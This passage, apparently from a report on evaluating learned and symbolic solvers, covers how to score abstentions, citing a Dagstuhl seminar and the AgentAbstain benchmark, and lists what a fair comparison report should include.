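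| Method | Needs a confidence score? |
|---|---|
| Counts of correct, wrong and unanswered tasks | No |
| Score plotted against the penalty | No |
| Risk-coverage curve, AURC and AUGRC | Yes |
| Comparison at equal coverage or equal error rate | Only for the solver whose threshold is adjusted |

### What a report should contain

In October 2025, organisers of the main solver competitions met at a seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany. *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, by Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues, reports that the organisers agreed that no universal method guarantees a fair evaluation. They favoured explicit, transparent decisions and several rankings that reflect different needs. A panel also called for complete results, including negative ones.

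Evaluators need to state explicitly how they treat non-answers. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, counts it as a failure if an agent rightly holds back but doesn't tell the user. Giving half credit in these cases hardly changed the ranking of 17 models (a rank correlation of 0.96 with the original), but giving full credit changed it noticeably (0.81). In Moon's experiment, applying two different rules for recognizing an abstention to the same replies changed one model's score by 0.27 points per question at λ = 3.

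A report that compares learned and symbolic solvers should include:

- the number of correct, unconfirmed, wrong and missing answers for each solver, by category and by type of verdict, with the reasons for the missing ones
- the rules for classifying malformed output, failed evidence and silence
- the chosen penalty, the costs behind it, and whether the solvers or their developers knew it in advance
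- scores over a range of penalties fixed before the results were known, with the tying penalty and a program that never answers as a baseline
- an uncertainty range for the difference between solvers, based on resampling families of related tasks
- the outcome of a manual check of every answer scored as wrong
- the prompt, the number of attempts per task, the computing resources, and the tasks used to set any confidence threshold
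- a risk-coverage curve for each solver that gives confidences, with the other solvers marked as points.
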